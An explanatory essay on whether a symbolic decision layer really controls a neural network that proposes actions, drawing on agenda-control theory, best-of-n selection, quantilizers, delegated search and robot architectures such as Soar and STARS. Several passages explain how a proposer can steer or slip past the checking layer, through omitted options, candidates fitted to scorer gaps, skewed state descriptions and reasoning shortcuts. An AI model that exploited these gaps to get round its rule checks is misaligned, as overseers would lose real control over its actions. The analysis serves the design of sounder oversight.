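# Whether a neural network that only proposes actions can be kept from selecting them in a hybrid system with a symbolic decision layer

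## What it means for a network to select an action

A hybrid, or neurosymbolic, AI system combines a neural network with a component that works by explicit rules, logic or search. In one common design, the network (the *proposer*) suggests a set of possible actions (the *candidate list*), and the symbolic component (the *symbolic executive*) scores them and picks one to carry out. Engineers like this design for work where mistakes have serious consequences, because the final choice seems to depend on rules that people wrote and can read. Whether it does depends on what "selecting an action" means, and people use the phrase in several senses.

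### Neural and symbolic components

A symbolic system represents concepts as discrete symbols and manipulates them by a fixed set of instructions, typically if-then rules such as "if the door is shut and the goal lies behind it, open the door." A neural, or connectionist, system consists of many simple units joined by weighted connections. Signals spread from the input units through the network to the output, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, point out that this makes the system less transparent. Its knowledge is spread across the whole network as a pattern of numbers, so nobody can read it as a list of facts.

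Symbolic systems and neural networks have nearly complementary weaknesses. A symbolic system takes a lot of manual work to set up, and it copes badly with raw perception and a changing world. A network learns from data and handles both better, but it makes things up and becomes unreliable outside its training data, as Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* explains. A network can also speed up symbolic search. The same article gives the example of Go, whose tree of possible moves contains about $10^{170}$ positions. No program can search them all, but a trained network can pick out a few promising moves for the search to examine.

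*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two parts of a hybrid system divide the work. The network recognises patterns, which helps it propose promising directions, and the symbolic structure provides the rigour that guarantees a correct result. Some researchers doubt that this combination is worthwhile. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, told *Nature* that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is probably a mistake. But this disagreement is mostly about performance, and a hybrid could perform very well while leaving it unclear whether the network or the symbolic layer is in control.

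Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, list nine patterns for interfacing neural and symbolic components, two of which matter most here. In one, a symbolic operator executes, checks, repairs or rejects the network's output. In the other, a symbolic search controls the process and calls the network as a subroutine. A block diagram of either pattern will show the decision in a symbolic component.

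### One decision cycle

The propose-then-pick scheme is older than today's networks. Soar, a rule-based architecture from the 1980s, proposes and evaluates "operators" before it selects one to apply, as *Agents in the Large* (2026) recounts. If the rules cannot settle on an operator, Soar opens a smaller problem whose solution breaks the tie. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) carries the scheme over to agents built on large language models, with stages for proposal, evaluation, selection and execution. Spelled out a little further, with a warehouse robot as the example, one cycle runs like this:

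1. Describe the state. Software turns camera images and sensor readings into a *state description*, such as "aisle 3 blocked, battery at 40 per cent".
2. Propose candidates. The proposer puts some options on the candidate list: wait, go round by aisle 5, call a person.
3. Predict outcomes. For each option, a model estimates what would follow.
4. Score. A *scorer* turns each predicted outcome into a number or a verdict.
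5. Pick. The executive takes the best-scoring option, or rejects them all and asks for a new list.
6. Execute. Motors, or other software, carry out the option, and the cycle starts again.

The fifth step has a compact form. Write $\mathcal{C}$ for the candidate list and $U(a)$ for the score of action $a$. The executive's pick is

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{C}} U(a),$$

that is, the member of the list with the highest score. It helps to open up $U$ as well. If $\hat{s}$ is the state description, $f$ the model that predicts outcomes and $u$ the rule that values them, then $U(a) = u(f(\hat{s}, a))$. People who say that the rules decide usually have $u$ in mind. But $u$ is only one of the four ingredients, and a network may supply any of the other three: the list, the state description or the predictions. In some agents a network supplies $u$ too. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*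 counts hand-written heuristics, learned values and the language model's own reasoning among the usual sources of scores.

### Three claims about the executive

At a minimum, the executive has a *veto*. It can reject a candidate action but cannot propose another. If it rejects every candidate and receives no new list, the system takes a preset *fallback action*, such as stopping. A veto sets a minimum standard for the system's actions but doesn't determine which of the acceptable actions the system takes.

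A stronger claim is that the executive chooses among options. This requires at least two acceptable candidates and a scorer whose ranking determines which one is chosen. Many systems don't meet the first condition. According to *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, many early language agents had the model propose one action, with no evaluation or selection stage. A rule checker added to such an agent can only veto the proposed action.

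The strongest claim is that the executive determines what the system does. If that were true, replacing the proposer with a different one would leave the system's behaviour much the same. A *swap test*, which replaces one component while keeping the other fixed, is the natural way to find out how far the claim holds.

A small example shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose four actions are available, and the executive's scorer rates D at 9, A at 7, B at 5 and C at 4.

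| Candidate list | Executive's pick | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | D | 9 |
| A, B, C | A | 7 |
| B, C | B | 5 |

The scorer is the same in every row, and the executive applies it without error. The system does A when the list is {A, B, C} and B when it is {B, C}. The executive never considers D, the action its scorer ranks first, because D is on neither list. The executive has a veto and chooses from several actions in both cases. The third claim is still false, because only the change in the list makes the system do B instead of A.

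Suppose the executive requires lists of at least $k$ candidates, and that no two actions tie. The highest-scoring action on a list wins, so the proposer can bring about any action that outscores at least $k-1$ others by listing it with only lower-scoring ones. Only the $k-1$ lowest-scoring actions are out of reach. With the four actions above and a minimum of two per list, that rules out C alone. With a thousand actions and a minimum of ten, it rules out nine. To steer toward a particular action, the proposer needs information about how the scorer will rank the candidates. A network without that information would still change the outcome, but haphazardly.

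The example does not make the executive idle, either. Hold the list {A, B, C} fixed, reverse the scorer's ranking, and the system does C. Both parts make a difference, and how much each one makes will vary from system to system. At one extreme the list leaves nothing out. SayCan, a kitchen robot that *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* discusses, has a fixed menu of 551 skills and evaluates every one, so there is no leaving an option off. (A language model supplies part of each score, so the network comes back in by another door.)

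A system's name or diagram is a poor guide to whether its network selects actions. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, complain that the label "planner" can cover a text generator, a procedure for walking through a graph, a delegator of tasks or a controller that holds the system to a commitment. Experts also describe hybrids in nearly opposite terms. Kotseruba and Tsotsos write of robots in which a symbolic planning module "determines the behavior of the system" while neural networks and similar techniques process sight and sound. Chiatti and colleagues, who advocate neurosymbolic design, say of game-playing and theorem-proving hybrids that "the decisions of the system take place within the black box neural network". Both descriptions may be right about their own examples, since the learned modules in the robots supply only perception, while the network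 in the game players also suggests moves.

### Routes by which a proposer can shape the choice

The network can influence which action is selected by leaving D off the list. It can also do so in at least five other ways, some of which require it to do more than write the list.

- *Omission*: the proposer leaves an option off the list, so the executive never scores it. No aim is necessary, since a network with poor *coverage*, meaning one that seldom lists the good options, has the same effect.
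- *Candidates fitted to the scorer*: the proposer comes up with options that score well because of a gap in the scorer, such as a plan whose main cost the scorer does not count.
- *The state description*: the executive scores candidates for the situation as the network describes it, which may not be the situation the system is in.
- *Predicted outcomes*: a learned model forecasts what each candidate would lead to, and its errors go straight into the scores.
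- *Details left open inside a candidate*: the executive approves "pick up the cup", and a network settles which cup, how fast and with what grip.
- *Training that couples the two parts*: the network learns from feedback that has passed through the rules, and it can learn to satisfy them in a way nobody intended.

The fourth route needs only small errors. In the example above, overestimating B by three points is enough to put it ahead of A. *A Symbolic Neural CPU for Quantization-Simulated Writeback and Interpretable Program Execution* (2026) notes the same effect in a working controller that scores actions through an approximate learned model, where slight errors in the predicted transitions can change the ranking of candidates.

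The details that a symbolic layer leaves open can make up most of a robot's behaviour. In *NS-VLA* (2026), a robot-control design, the symbolic layer supplies only the structure of the plan and a gate on its execution. Neural networks handle perception, control and matching words to objects. *HARMONIC* (2024) has a strategic layer that plans and a tactical layer that makes its own decisions about robot control, including reflexes such as avoiding a collision. The symbolic layer in the first design and the strategic layer in the second settle the outline of what the robot does.

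The state description and the training route often work together. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard illustration. A self-driving car has a network that outputs symbols such as "pedestrian" and "red light", and a rule that says to stop for either. Training rewards the correct action but never checks the symbols, so the network can learn to output "red light" for pedestrians as well, and the car still stops whenever it should. Suppose the car then gets an emergency rule that lets it proceed if no pedestrian is in the road. When a pedestrian steps out, the network outputs a red light and no pedestrian, and the executive follows its rule correctly and drives on.

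Marconato and colleagues call such cases *reasoning shortcuts*. Accuracy on the training task cannot reveal them, because the final answers are right. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example. A network is given three images of handwritten digits and trained only on the constraint that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can satisfy this constraint perfectly by reading every image as zero.

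### What a defender of the design may claim

The case for the symbolic layer is still strong if it is stated carefully. Marra and colleagues distinguish encouraging compliance from enforcing it. A penalty during training encourages a network to comply, but it permits trade-offs and guarantees nothing about future inputs. An explicit decision layer can check, restrict, repair or reject each proposed action against a formal specification while the system runs. This fully supports the first claim, provided that the layer receives every action and represents it correctly.

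*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), a conceptual work without experiments, gives three conditions under which every act that passes the checkpoint carries a verified authorisation: a correct checkpoint stands on every path to execution, the cryptographic keys are intact, and the system executes exactly the act it verified. The third condition is harder to meet when the verified act leaves details open. If the executive verified "pick up the cup" and the network chose the grip, the executed act includes a detail that the executive did not verify.

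*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) states the design more boldly. In its system for engineering simulation and space operations, learned models propose, rank and accelerate. A rules engine checks each consequential action against hard limits and blocks any that violates them, however good it looks otherwise. Validated physics models then confirm and decide. The paper's slogan is that an AI must never decide what counts as safe, and the architecture is a reasonable way to pursue that. But deciding what counts as safe is different from deciding which safe action to take, and the learned models influence the second decision by design because they rank as well as propose.

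There is also some evidence that GURU's symbolic layer contributes to its results. In one test on aircraft simulations, removing the layer lowered the system's score by 13 points on a measure of how well it captured the thin layer of air along the aircraft's surface. This is half of a swap test, because it shows that the rules affect the result but not how much the result would change with different learned models behind the same rules.

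For the second claim, the defender can argue that people can inspect the choice. Anyone with the list and the scores can retrace why A beat B. Marra and colleagues note that such a trace is faithful to the symbolic computation but does not explain how the network produced the symbols that went in. People can also edit the rules directly. Chiatti and colleagues observe that a user could give a Go program new rules of play and it would keep working, though possibly less well.

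The architecture alone cannot establish the third claim. Mättas and colleagues report that the formal guarantees in their survey hold for particular components under stated assumptions, not for whole systems. Marra and colleagues warn that a system may provably meet its specification and still not do what the user meant. Their list of open research problems includes establishing when guarantees about the parts also hold for the behaviour of the complete system.

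## Choosing from a list someone else wrote

Political scientists call the power to decide which options reach a vote *agenda control*. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) presents the standard model, which has nearly the same structure as a system where one part proposes actions and a symbolic executive chooses among them. An official, the *setter*, puts one budget to the voters. If a majority rejects it, an amount fixed by law applies instead. Nobody else may propose a budget, so the voters cannot hold out for the amount they would like best.

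Romer and Rosenthal assume that the setter wants the largest budget that will pass. They have in mind someone like a school superintendent, who may sincerely believe that more spending is good for the community.

### A budget vote, worked through

Suppose a single voter, standing in for the majority, has an ideal budget of 100 and dislikes overspending exactly as much as underspending. If the fallback is 40, which is 60 below the ideal, the voter will accept anything up to 60 above the ideal. The setter proposes 160 and gets it (assuming, as Romer and Rosenthal do, that an indifferent voter votes yes). If the fallback is 90, the voter accepts nothing above 110.

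The ceiling is twice the ideal, minus the fallback, so each unit added to the fallback lowers the budget by one. Once the fallback reaches 100, the setter can't get any increase. The voter's tastes never change, and the voter makes no mistakes.

Romer and Rosenthal prove a more general version for many voters, each of whom has one ideal budget and likes other budgets less the further they lie above or below it. As long as the fallback is below the median ideal, lowering it never lowers the budget that passes. Their example is a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will approve for the new one, although in a standard cost-benefit analysis the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the old one's quality. If the old bridge is bad enough, the voters approve a new one so expensive that every voter would have preferred a cheaper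 one.

### The evidence from Oregon

Oregon's school districts offered an unusually good test because state law set the fallback, which was the amount a district could levy without a vote. This amount was based on the district's finances in 1916 and grew 6 per cent a year. It varied widely between districts and was zero in many. If voters rejected a budget, the district could try again a limited number of times.

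Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analysed 111 districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. They estimated that a district needed about $211 per student to keep its schools open. Districts whose fallback budget was just below that threshold proposed budgets 14.3 per cent higher than those of districts just above it. The 14.3 per cent estimate is imprecise, but it is nearly three times its standard error. Some districts that failed to pass a budget did close their schools for months, so the threat was real.

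The same data don't fit the simplest version of the model, in which a setter knows exactly what voters will accept and narrowly wins every vote. Only 69 of the 111 districts passed a budget at the first attempt, while 25 needed two attempts, 13 needed three and 4 needed four. Setters also didn't seem to learn much from losing. Of the 42 that lost the first vote, 16 proposed the same figure again and three asked for slightly more. So a setter can have a good deal of influence without knowing the voters' limits precisely, but not knowing them leads to failed proposals.

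Ladha and colleagues also estimated that voters overlooked nearly all of the state aid their district received. If so, voters thought the fallback was worse than it was, which gave the setter more power. This resembles a network's influence through the state description, because the chooser compares the options correctly but is misinformed about one of them. Banks (1990), in *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information*, studied the case where only the setter knows for certain what would follow a rejection. Voters can then learn something about the fallback from the proposal, and a clever setter takes that into account.

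I would put less weight on the state-aid estimate than on the fallback effect.

*Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (Stevens and Mason, 1996) examined Oregon votes from 1981 to 1986 and found that large districts used state aid to replace local property tax almost dollar for dollar. That would not have happened if voters had overlooked the aid entirely. But Stevens and Mason, too, found that large districts relied on inadequate fallback budgets.

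Oregon later changed the fallback. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed each district at least the previous year's spending in dollars, however its residents voted. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) used the change to test the theory again. They found that with the safety net in place, the setter was much less able to win large budgets by threatening voters with something worse.

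Some setters don't use this power. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 New York school districts and found that large districts behaved more like budget-maximisers, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted.

### A floor and no more

The budget vote generalises to any executive that picks the highest score. Let $a_0$ be the fallback action and $U$ the scorer. Suppose the proposer controls the whole list, can predict the scores, and may submit a single candidate, and suppose that ties go to the candidate. Then the proposer can obtain an available action $a$ exactly when

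$$U(a) \ge U(a_0).$$

The proof has two cases. If $a$ scores at least as well as the fallback, the proposer lists $a$ alone and the executive takes it. If $a$ scores worse, the executive will not select it, whatever else is on the list, because the fallback is better. The only guarantee is therefore that the executive's choice scores at least $U(a_0)$. Requiring a minimum list length adds little to this, since the proposer can pad the list.

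In the earlier example, D scored 9, A 7, B 5 and C 4. A fallback that scores 4.5 rules out C, but the proposer can still get any of the other three selected. A fallback that scores 6 rules out B as well. An engineer can get the same protection by having the executive add a candidate to every list, such as a serviceable plan written by hand. If that plan scores 6, no action that scores below 6 can be selected.

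For many machines, the fallback is to stop. Stopping may be safest, but if the scorer gives it a very low score, almost any plan will beat it. The robot's executive is then like an Oregon voter who must choose between the proposed school budget and a closed school.

### Formal and real authority

The Oregon voters lost out because the option they wanted wasn't on the ballot. A decision-maker who is free to choose anything can still lose control for lack of information. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a boss can always overrule a subordinate. But some possible projects are very bad, and a boss who can't tell which ones does better approving the subordinate's suggestion than picking one at random.

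In their model the boss learns what the projects are worth with probability $E$, and the subordinate does so with probability $e$. An informed boss takes her favourite project, worth $B$ to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favourite, which is worth a fraction $\alpha$ of $B$ to her on average, and she approves it. Before subtracting the cost of her own research, she can expect

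$$E\,B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B.$$

Suppose $E$ is 0.2, $e$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.6. The boss chooses for herself 20 per cent of the time and approves the subordinate's favourite 72 per cent of the time. In the other 8 per cent, neither knows enough to act. On average she gets about 63 per cent of $B$. She has full formal authority in all three cases. Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency shift real authority to the subordinate, because they leave the boss less time to learn about the options.

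A rule engine that scores plans using the network's own forecasts is much like the uninformed boss, because it has the authority to overrule the network but no independent grounds for doing so. A separate sensor or a physics simulator would raise the rule engine's $E$. The theory's claim that close supervision discourages the subordinate from looking for good projects carries over less well, since the proposals of a network with fixed weights don't get worse when a rule engine overrules it.

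### A proposer that only samples

So far the proposer has had an aim. Many networks in hybrid systems just sample: the network draws $n$ candidates independently from a probability distribution $p$, and the executive takes the one with the highest score. Machine learning researchers call this *best-of-n*. There is no strategy here, but the executive still can't choose an action that isn't on the list, so

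$$\Pr(\text{executive picks } a) \le 1-(1-p(a))^n \le n\,p(a).$$

The middle expression is the chance that $a$ appears at least once. With $n=16$, an action that the network proposes 1 per cent of the time appears on only 15 per cent of lists. Getting it onto 95 per cent of lists takes 299 draws per list. These figures assume independent draws. Language models often produce near-duplicates, so a list of sixteen may contain only a few different ideas.

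With best-of-n, the executive is much better at suppressing actions than at promoting them. Suppose the network proposes some action half the time and the scorer ranks it last. The executive picks it only if all sixteen draws are that action, which happens about once in 65,000 lists. But sixteen draws can make a favored action at most sixteen times as likely as it was, so an action the network almost never proposes will still rarely be chosen.

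A single number can summarise how far the executive moves the system away from the network's habits. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* averages the logarithm of the ratio between an action's new probability and its old one, weighting each action by its new probability. To compute it, replace each candidate's score by its rank $v$, the share of the network's output that it beats. If there are no ties, a single draw is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1, and the best of $n$ draws has density $n v^{n-1}$. The divergence is then

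$$\int_0^1 n v^{n-1}\ln\!\left(n v^{n-1}\right)dv = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this formula is an upper bound when the network has a limited set of possible outputs. For $n=16$ it gives 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so the executive's pick is typically about six times as likely as it would be from the network alone. For $n=1{,}000$ it gives 5.9 nats. Doubling a long list adds only about 0.7 nats.

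### Quantilizers

Staying close to the network's habits can also be a safety feature. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, an agent that deliberately doesn't take the best-scoring action. It ranks actions by score, keeps the top fraction $q$ of some base distribution $p$, and picks at random from what is left. With $q=0.1$, it samples from the best tenth. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), explains the motivation with the example of an agent that is told only to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash.

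No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $p$. It follows that for any cost $c$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{p}[c],$$

where $Q(a)$ is the probability that the quantilizer takes action $a$. The designer doesn't need to know what $c$ is. If the base distribution causes a market crash one time in a million, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ causes one at most ten times in a million, even though its scorer ignores crashes.

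Best-of-$n$ obeys the same inequality with $n$ in place of $1/q$, so an executive that picks from sixteen samples also has a bound on its risk, whether or not anyone intended it. The bound is relative to $p$, which is reassuring if $p$ is the record of careful human operators. But if $p$ is the network's own output, the safety of the result depends on the network, and the executive can multiply any risk already present in that output.

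A quantilizer isn't always the right choice, even with a good $p$. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) finds that a quantilizer has the best guaranteed performance when the demonstrations are good enough and the score overestimates performance. If the score underestimates performance, either plain imitation or full optimisation gives a better guarantee.

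### Why harder selection can backfire

A longer list gives the executive more to choose from. This helps if the scorer is exact, but only up to a point if the scorer is imperfect. Suppose that a network answers 10 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, and that the scorer gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones, except that one output in 10,000 is a wrong answer that gets a 2.

| Draws | Chance that a flawed candidate is on the list | Chance that the pick is correct |
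|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 16 | 0.16% | 81% |
| 100 | 1% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 37% |

If the scorer wrongly gives a rare action the highest score, that action is unlikely to appear on a short list, but it usually appears on a very long one, and the symbolic layer then selects it. This can happen by chance, though a proposer trained against the scorer may produce such an action sooner, as has happened in program search.

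Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out the general theory. They compare the executive's pick with that of some better policy $\pi^*$, and define the coverage coefficient

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{p(y)}\right].$$

If $\pi^*$ always gives one particular answer and the network gives that answer 1 per cent of the time, $C$ is 100. A large $C$ therefore means poor coverage. Let $\varepsilon$ be the scorer's root-mean-square error on the network's own output. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method there are cases where the pick falls short of $\pi^*$ by at least $\tfrac14\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, however many samples it uses. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, with an error of 0.04 and a $C$ of 100, that shortfall is at least 0.1. Lowering this limit requires a better scorer or a better proposer.

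For best-of-n on the same scale, they show that the shortfall is at most about

$$\frac{C\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

The first term shrinks as the list grows, because good answers are more likely to be on it. The second grows, because a longer list includes more of the rare outputs where the scorer is least reliable. Without the logarithm and constants, and with $C=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the sum is 0.27 at 50 draws, 0.19 at 160 and 1.0 at 10,000. A shortfall of 1.0 is the whole scale, so at 10,000 draws the bound guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the growth does occur, so it isn't just a weakness of the proof.

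Their experiments show the effect with a weak scorer. They had a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, answer school maths problems, and used four learned scorers of different sizes to pick from 8,192 answers per problem. Accuracy ended up 5.6 per cent below that of a single unselected answer with the smallest scorer, and 13.1 per cent above it with the largest. A long list reduced accuracy only when the scorer was poor.

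Huang and colleagues propose a more cautious selection method. It sets a cutoff from the sampled scores and accepts a candidate with a probability that rises with its margin over the cutoff, so one unusually high score doesn't automatically win. Its guarantee matches the theoretical limit up to a constant and doesn't get worse as the list grows. In the test with the smallest scorer, the method did 0.9 per cent better than taking a single answer, while best-of-n did 5.6 per cent worse. With good scorers the two methods were about level, and many of the differences were within the noise.

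### Delegated search

The floor result assumed a proposer that could put forward any action. Real proposers have to find their candidates first, which gives the executive some leverage. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, study a principal who delegates a search to an agent with different interests, as when a regulator lets two companies work out how to structure their merger. The agent draws $n$ possible solutions independently, each with a value $x$ to the principal and a value $y$ to the agent. The agent then shows the principal one solution, which the principal can only accept or reject. If the principal rejects it, both get nothing.

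The principal can still secure at least half of what she would expect from seeing all $n$ solutions and taking the best, by announcing a threshold $\theta$ in advance and accepting any solution worth at least $\theta$ to her. One threshold that works is the median value of the best of the $n$ solutions.

The proof is short. Write $x_*$ for the best of the $n$ values, and $(x_i-\theta)^+$ for the amount by which draw $i$ exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't. The best draw can't be worth more than the threshold plus all the excesses together:

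$$\mathbb{E}[x_*] \le \theta + \sum_i \mathbb{E}[(x_i-\theta)^+].$$

Half the time at least one draw clears the threshold. The agent then proposes one that does, since a rejection would bring him nothing, and this gives the principal at least $\theta/2$ on average. Now take any draw $i$. With probability at least one half, none of the other draws clears the threshold. If $i$ clears it in such a case, the agent has nothing else to offer, and the principal gets the whole excess. Adding these up, she receives at least

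$$\tfrac12\theta + \tfrac12\sum_i \mathbb{E}[(x_i-\theta)^+] \ge \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[x_*].$$

If there are ties at the median, she may need to accept only values strictly above $\theta$. The argument comes from work on *prophet inequalities*, which concern a gambler who sees prizes one at a time and must take or leave each one. Here, the agent's preferences correspond to the order in which the prizes arrive.

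Suppose, for example, that the values are uniform between 0 and 1, $n$ is 16, and the agent's interests are the exact opposite of the principal's. The best draw is worth 0.94 on average. If the principal accepts anything, the agent gives her the worst draw, worth 0.06. The median threshold, 0.958, gets her at least 0.48, although she gets nothing half the time. A threshold of 0.8 gets her at least 0.78, because at least one draw meets it 97 per cent of the time.

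Kleinberg and Kleinberg show that half of what the principal would average by choosing for herself is still the most that anyone can promise her in general. Suppose ordinary solutions are worth 1, and one search in a hundred also turns up a solution worth 100, which the agent likes less. If the principal accepts ordinary solutions, the agent always gives her one, worth 1. If she accepts only the rare solution, she gets 100 one time in a hundred and nothing otherwise. She averages 1 either way, but would average 1.99 if she chose for herself.

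The threshold rule doesn't require knowing what the agent wants. If the two sets of values are independent and vary continuously, the guarantee rises to $1-1/e$, or about 63 per cent. Kleinberg and Kleinberg also prove that anything a more elaborate procedure can achieve, such as asking for several candidates and choosing among them, can also be achieved with a single proposal and a suitable acceptance rule. *Delegated Stochastic Probing* (2020) extends the approach to a broader class of search problems.

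A symbolic executive could use such a rule directly, by rejecting any plan below a preset score. Whether it would get the guarantee depends on several assumptions that a neural proposer may break:

- The principal knows $n$ and how good the draws tend to be. Retraining the network or moving it to a new setting changes the distribution, and the old threshold may then reject everything or let nearly everything through.
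- The draws are independent. A network that writes each candidate after reading the previous ones doesn't satisfy this, and the step about "none of the other draws" no longer follows.
- The principal sees the true value of the proposal. An executive sees only a score, and a proposer that searches for candidates above the threshold may find the scorer's mistakes.
- No solution is worth less than a rejection. A plan that wrecks the robot is, and half of a good average is little use if the scorer lets through a plan like that.
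- The agent proposes an acceptable solution whenever he has found one. A network that has no information about the threshold may submit a bad candidate and discard a good one.

Even when all of these hold, the guarantee is only half the value of the best solution *among the agent's draws*. In the four-action example, if the network never draws D, the best action the search can find is A, worth 7. The executive is then guaranteed at most 3.5, although an action worth 9 was available.

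## Robots with a symbolic executive

In several robots, the symbolic layer generates its own list of candidate actions instead of receiving it from another component. A neural network in these robots affects behavior mainly through what the robot perceives and how it carries out the chosen actions.

### Soar

*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes how Soar divides each decision among separate if-then rules. Proposal rules test working memory, a store of symbols that describes the current situation and goals, and propose every operator that fits. Evaluation rules add preferences, such as "A is better than B" or "reject C". A fixed procedure then uses these preferences to select an operator, and application rules carry it out.

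Laird's example is a robot that builds a tower of blocks. If the robot could unstack any of three blocks, the same proposal rule fires three times and creates three operators. An evaluation rule can then reject any operator that would move a block already in the tower. If the rules don't determine which operator to select, Soar opens a subproblem, where it can simulate each option before committing to one.

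Soar can omit a good move even without a neural network. Programmers often build knowledge of the task into its proposal rules so that it won't propose every legal move, and those rules may exclude a good one. But a programmer can find and correct the rule responsible.

Soar can also learn numeric preferences from reward, but according to Laird, these affect the selection only if the other preferences don't settle it. A hand-written rule against collisions therefore always overrides a learned preference for speed. The more often the hand-written rules leave the choice open, the less this restriction achieves. If they only forbid collisions, the learned preferences determine almost everything else.

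Kotseruba and Tsotsos point out that Soar has no real perceptual system for physical sensors, so each robot's builders must add their own to turn sensor data into symbols in working memory.

### STARS: a symbolic filter with a neural choice

Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis*, connected a Soar agent to a language model. The agent controlled a simulated one-armed robot that had to tidy a kitchen, store groceries and clear an office desk. For each object it needed a goal, such as "the mug is in the cupboard and the cupboard is closed". In earlier versions a person supplied these goals. The new method, STARS (Search Tree, Analyze and Repair, and Selection), gets them from language models:

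1. GPT-3 generates many candidate goals for the object.
2. The agent simulates using each one. It checks whether it can parse the sentence, whether it can see the objects mentioned, and whether the robot can do what the goal requires.
3. If a candidate fails, the agent returns it to GPT-3 with the reason, such as "No. Rack is not grabbable", and gets new candidates.
4. GPT-4 receives a numbered list of the surviving candidates and replies with the number of the most reasonable one.
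5. In some runs, a user then accepts or rejects the goal.

In the fourth step, a network makes the choice, while the symbolic agent has a veto and can ask for replacements. This reverses the usual description of a hybrid system. Kirk and colleagues tested the steps in different combinations and measured the percentage of each task that the robot completed without a user's help.

| Method | Kitchen | Groceries | Office |
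|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier prompting method | 52.5 | 66.7 | 35.7 |
| Many candidates | 50.0 | 66.7 | 21.4 |
| Many candidates, GPT-4 selects | 40.0 | 66.7 | 21.4 |
| Many candidates, agent checks and repairs | 77.5 | 77.8 | 64.3 |
| All steps (STARS) | 77.5 | 94.4 | 92.9 |

GPT-4's selection didn't help when the agent hadn't checked the list of candidate goals. Once the agent had removed the unusable goals, GPT-4's selection raised completion by 17 percentage points on groceries and 29 in the office. It made no difference in the kitchen, because the agent couldn't tell clean mugs from dirty ones. When Kirk and colleagues told GPT-4 to assume that dishes on the table were dirty, completion there rose to 92.5 per cent. The state description lacked this information, and checking the candidates could not have supplied it.

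Depending on the task, 58 to 85 per cent of the responses were goals the robot couldn't have used. Repair also improved coverage. The earlier prompting method produced at least one usable goal that matched the user's preferences for only 15 of the 35 kitchen objects, while STARS produced one for all 35. An executive can therefore improve proposals as well as veto them if it also gives the proposer the reason for a rejection.

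When a user approved or corrected the goals, both the earlier method and STARS completed every task. STARS reduced the number of words needed from the user from 403 to 127 in the kitchen, from 92 to 44 for groceries, and from 184 to 60 in the office. Most of the user's replies were just yes or no.

The models are several generations old, the robot was simulated, and each figure comes from a single run, except for the full method, which was run ten times. The percentages are a poor guide to what a current model would do, but the difference between checked and unchecked lists is large enough to take seriously.

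STARS also shows that a network can influence a robot's actions after the robot has stopped using it. Soar's learning mechanism, *chunking*, turns the results of a subproblem into permanent rules. When the robot repeated a task it had learned with a user's approval, it completed the whole task without consulting a language model. Replacing the model would not change how the robot performed that task, because the model's suggestions were already part of the robot's rules. *NL2GenSym* (2025) puts a model's suggestions into rules more directly, by having language models write Soar rules from descriptions in ordinary language. People can still read and edit such rules, but they can no longer assume that a person chose them.

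### HARMONIC and OntoAgent

HARMONIC, the two-layer robot design introduced earlier, gives its symbolic part more authority. Its strategic layer runs OntoAgent, a reasoning system that works from explicit knowledge and makes its own plans. *Why Cognitive Robotics Matters* (Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues, 2026) describes four stores of knowledge that OntoAgent draws on: a model of the concepts in its domain, scripts for carrying out tasks, a memory of past events, and a model of the current situation. Before each step of a plan, OntoAgent checks that the step's preconditions hold. If one doesn't, it looks for a way to satisfy it, such as asking a teammate for information.

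The drawback is the work needed to build the system's knowledge resources. *HARMONIC*, which introduced the system in 2024, reports 9,000 concepts and about 25,000 word and phrase senses. In *LLMs as Knowledge Workers*, Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues acknowledge that building such resources by hand is a bottleneck and propose a neurosymbolic way around it. According to a later paper on *HARMONIC*, most robot builders avoid the problem by having a language model do the planning.

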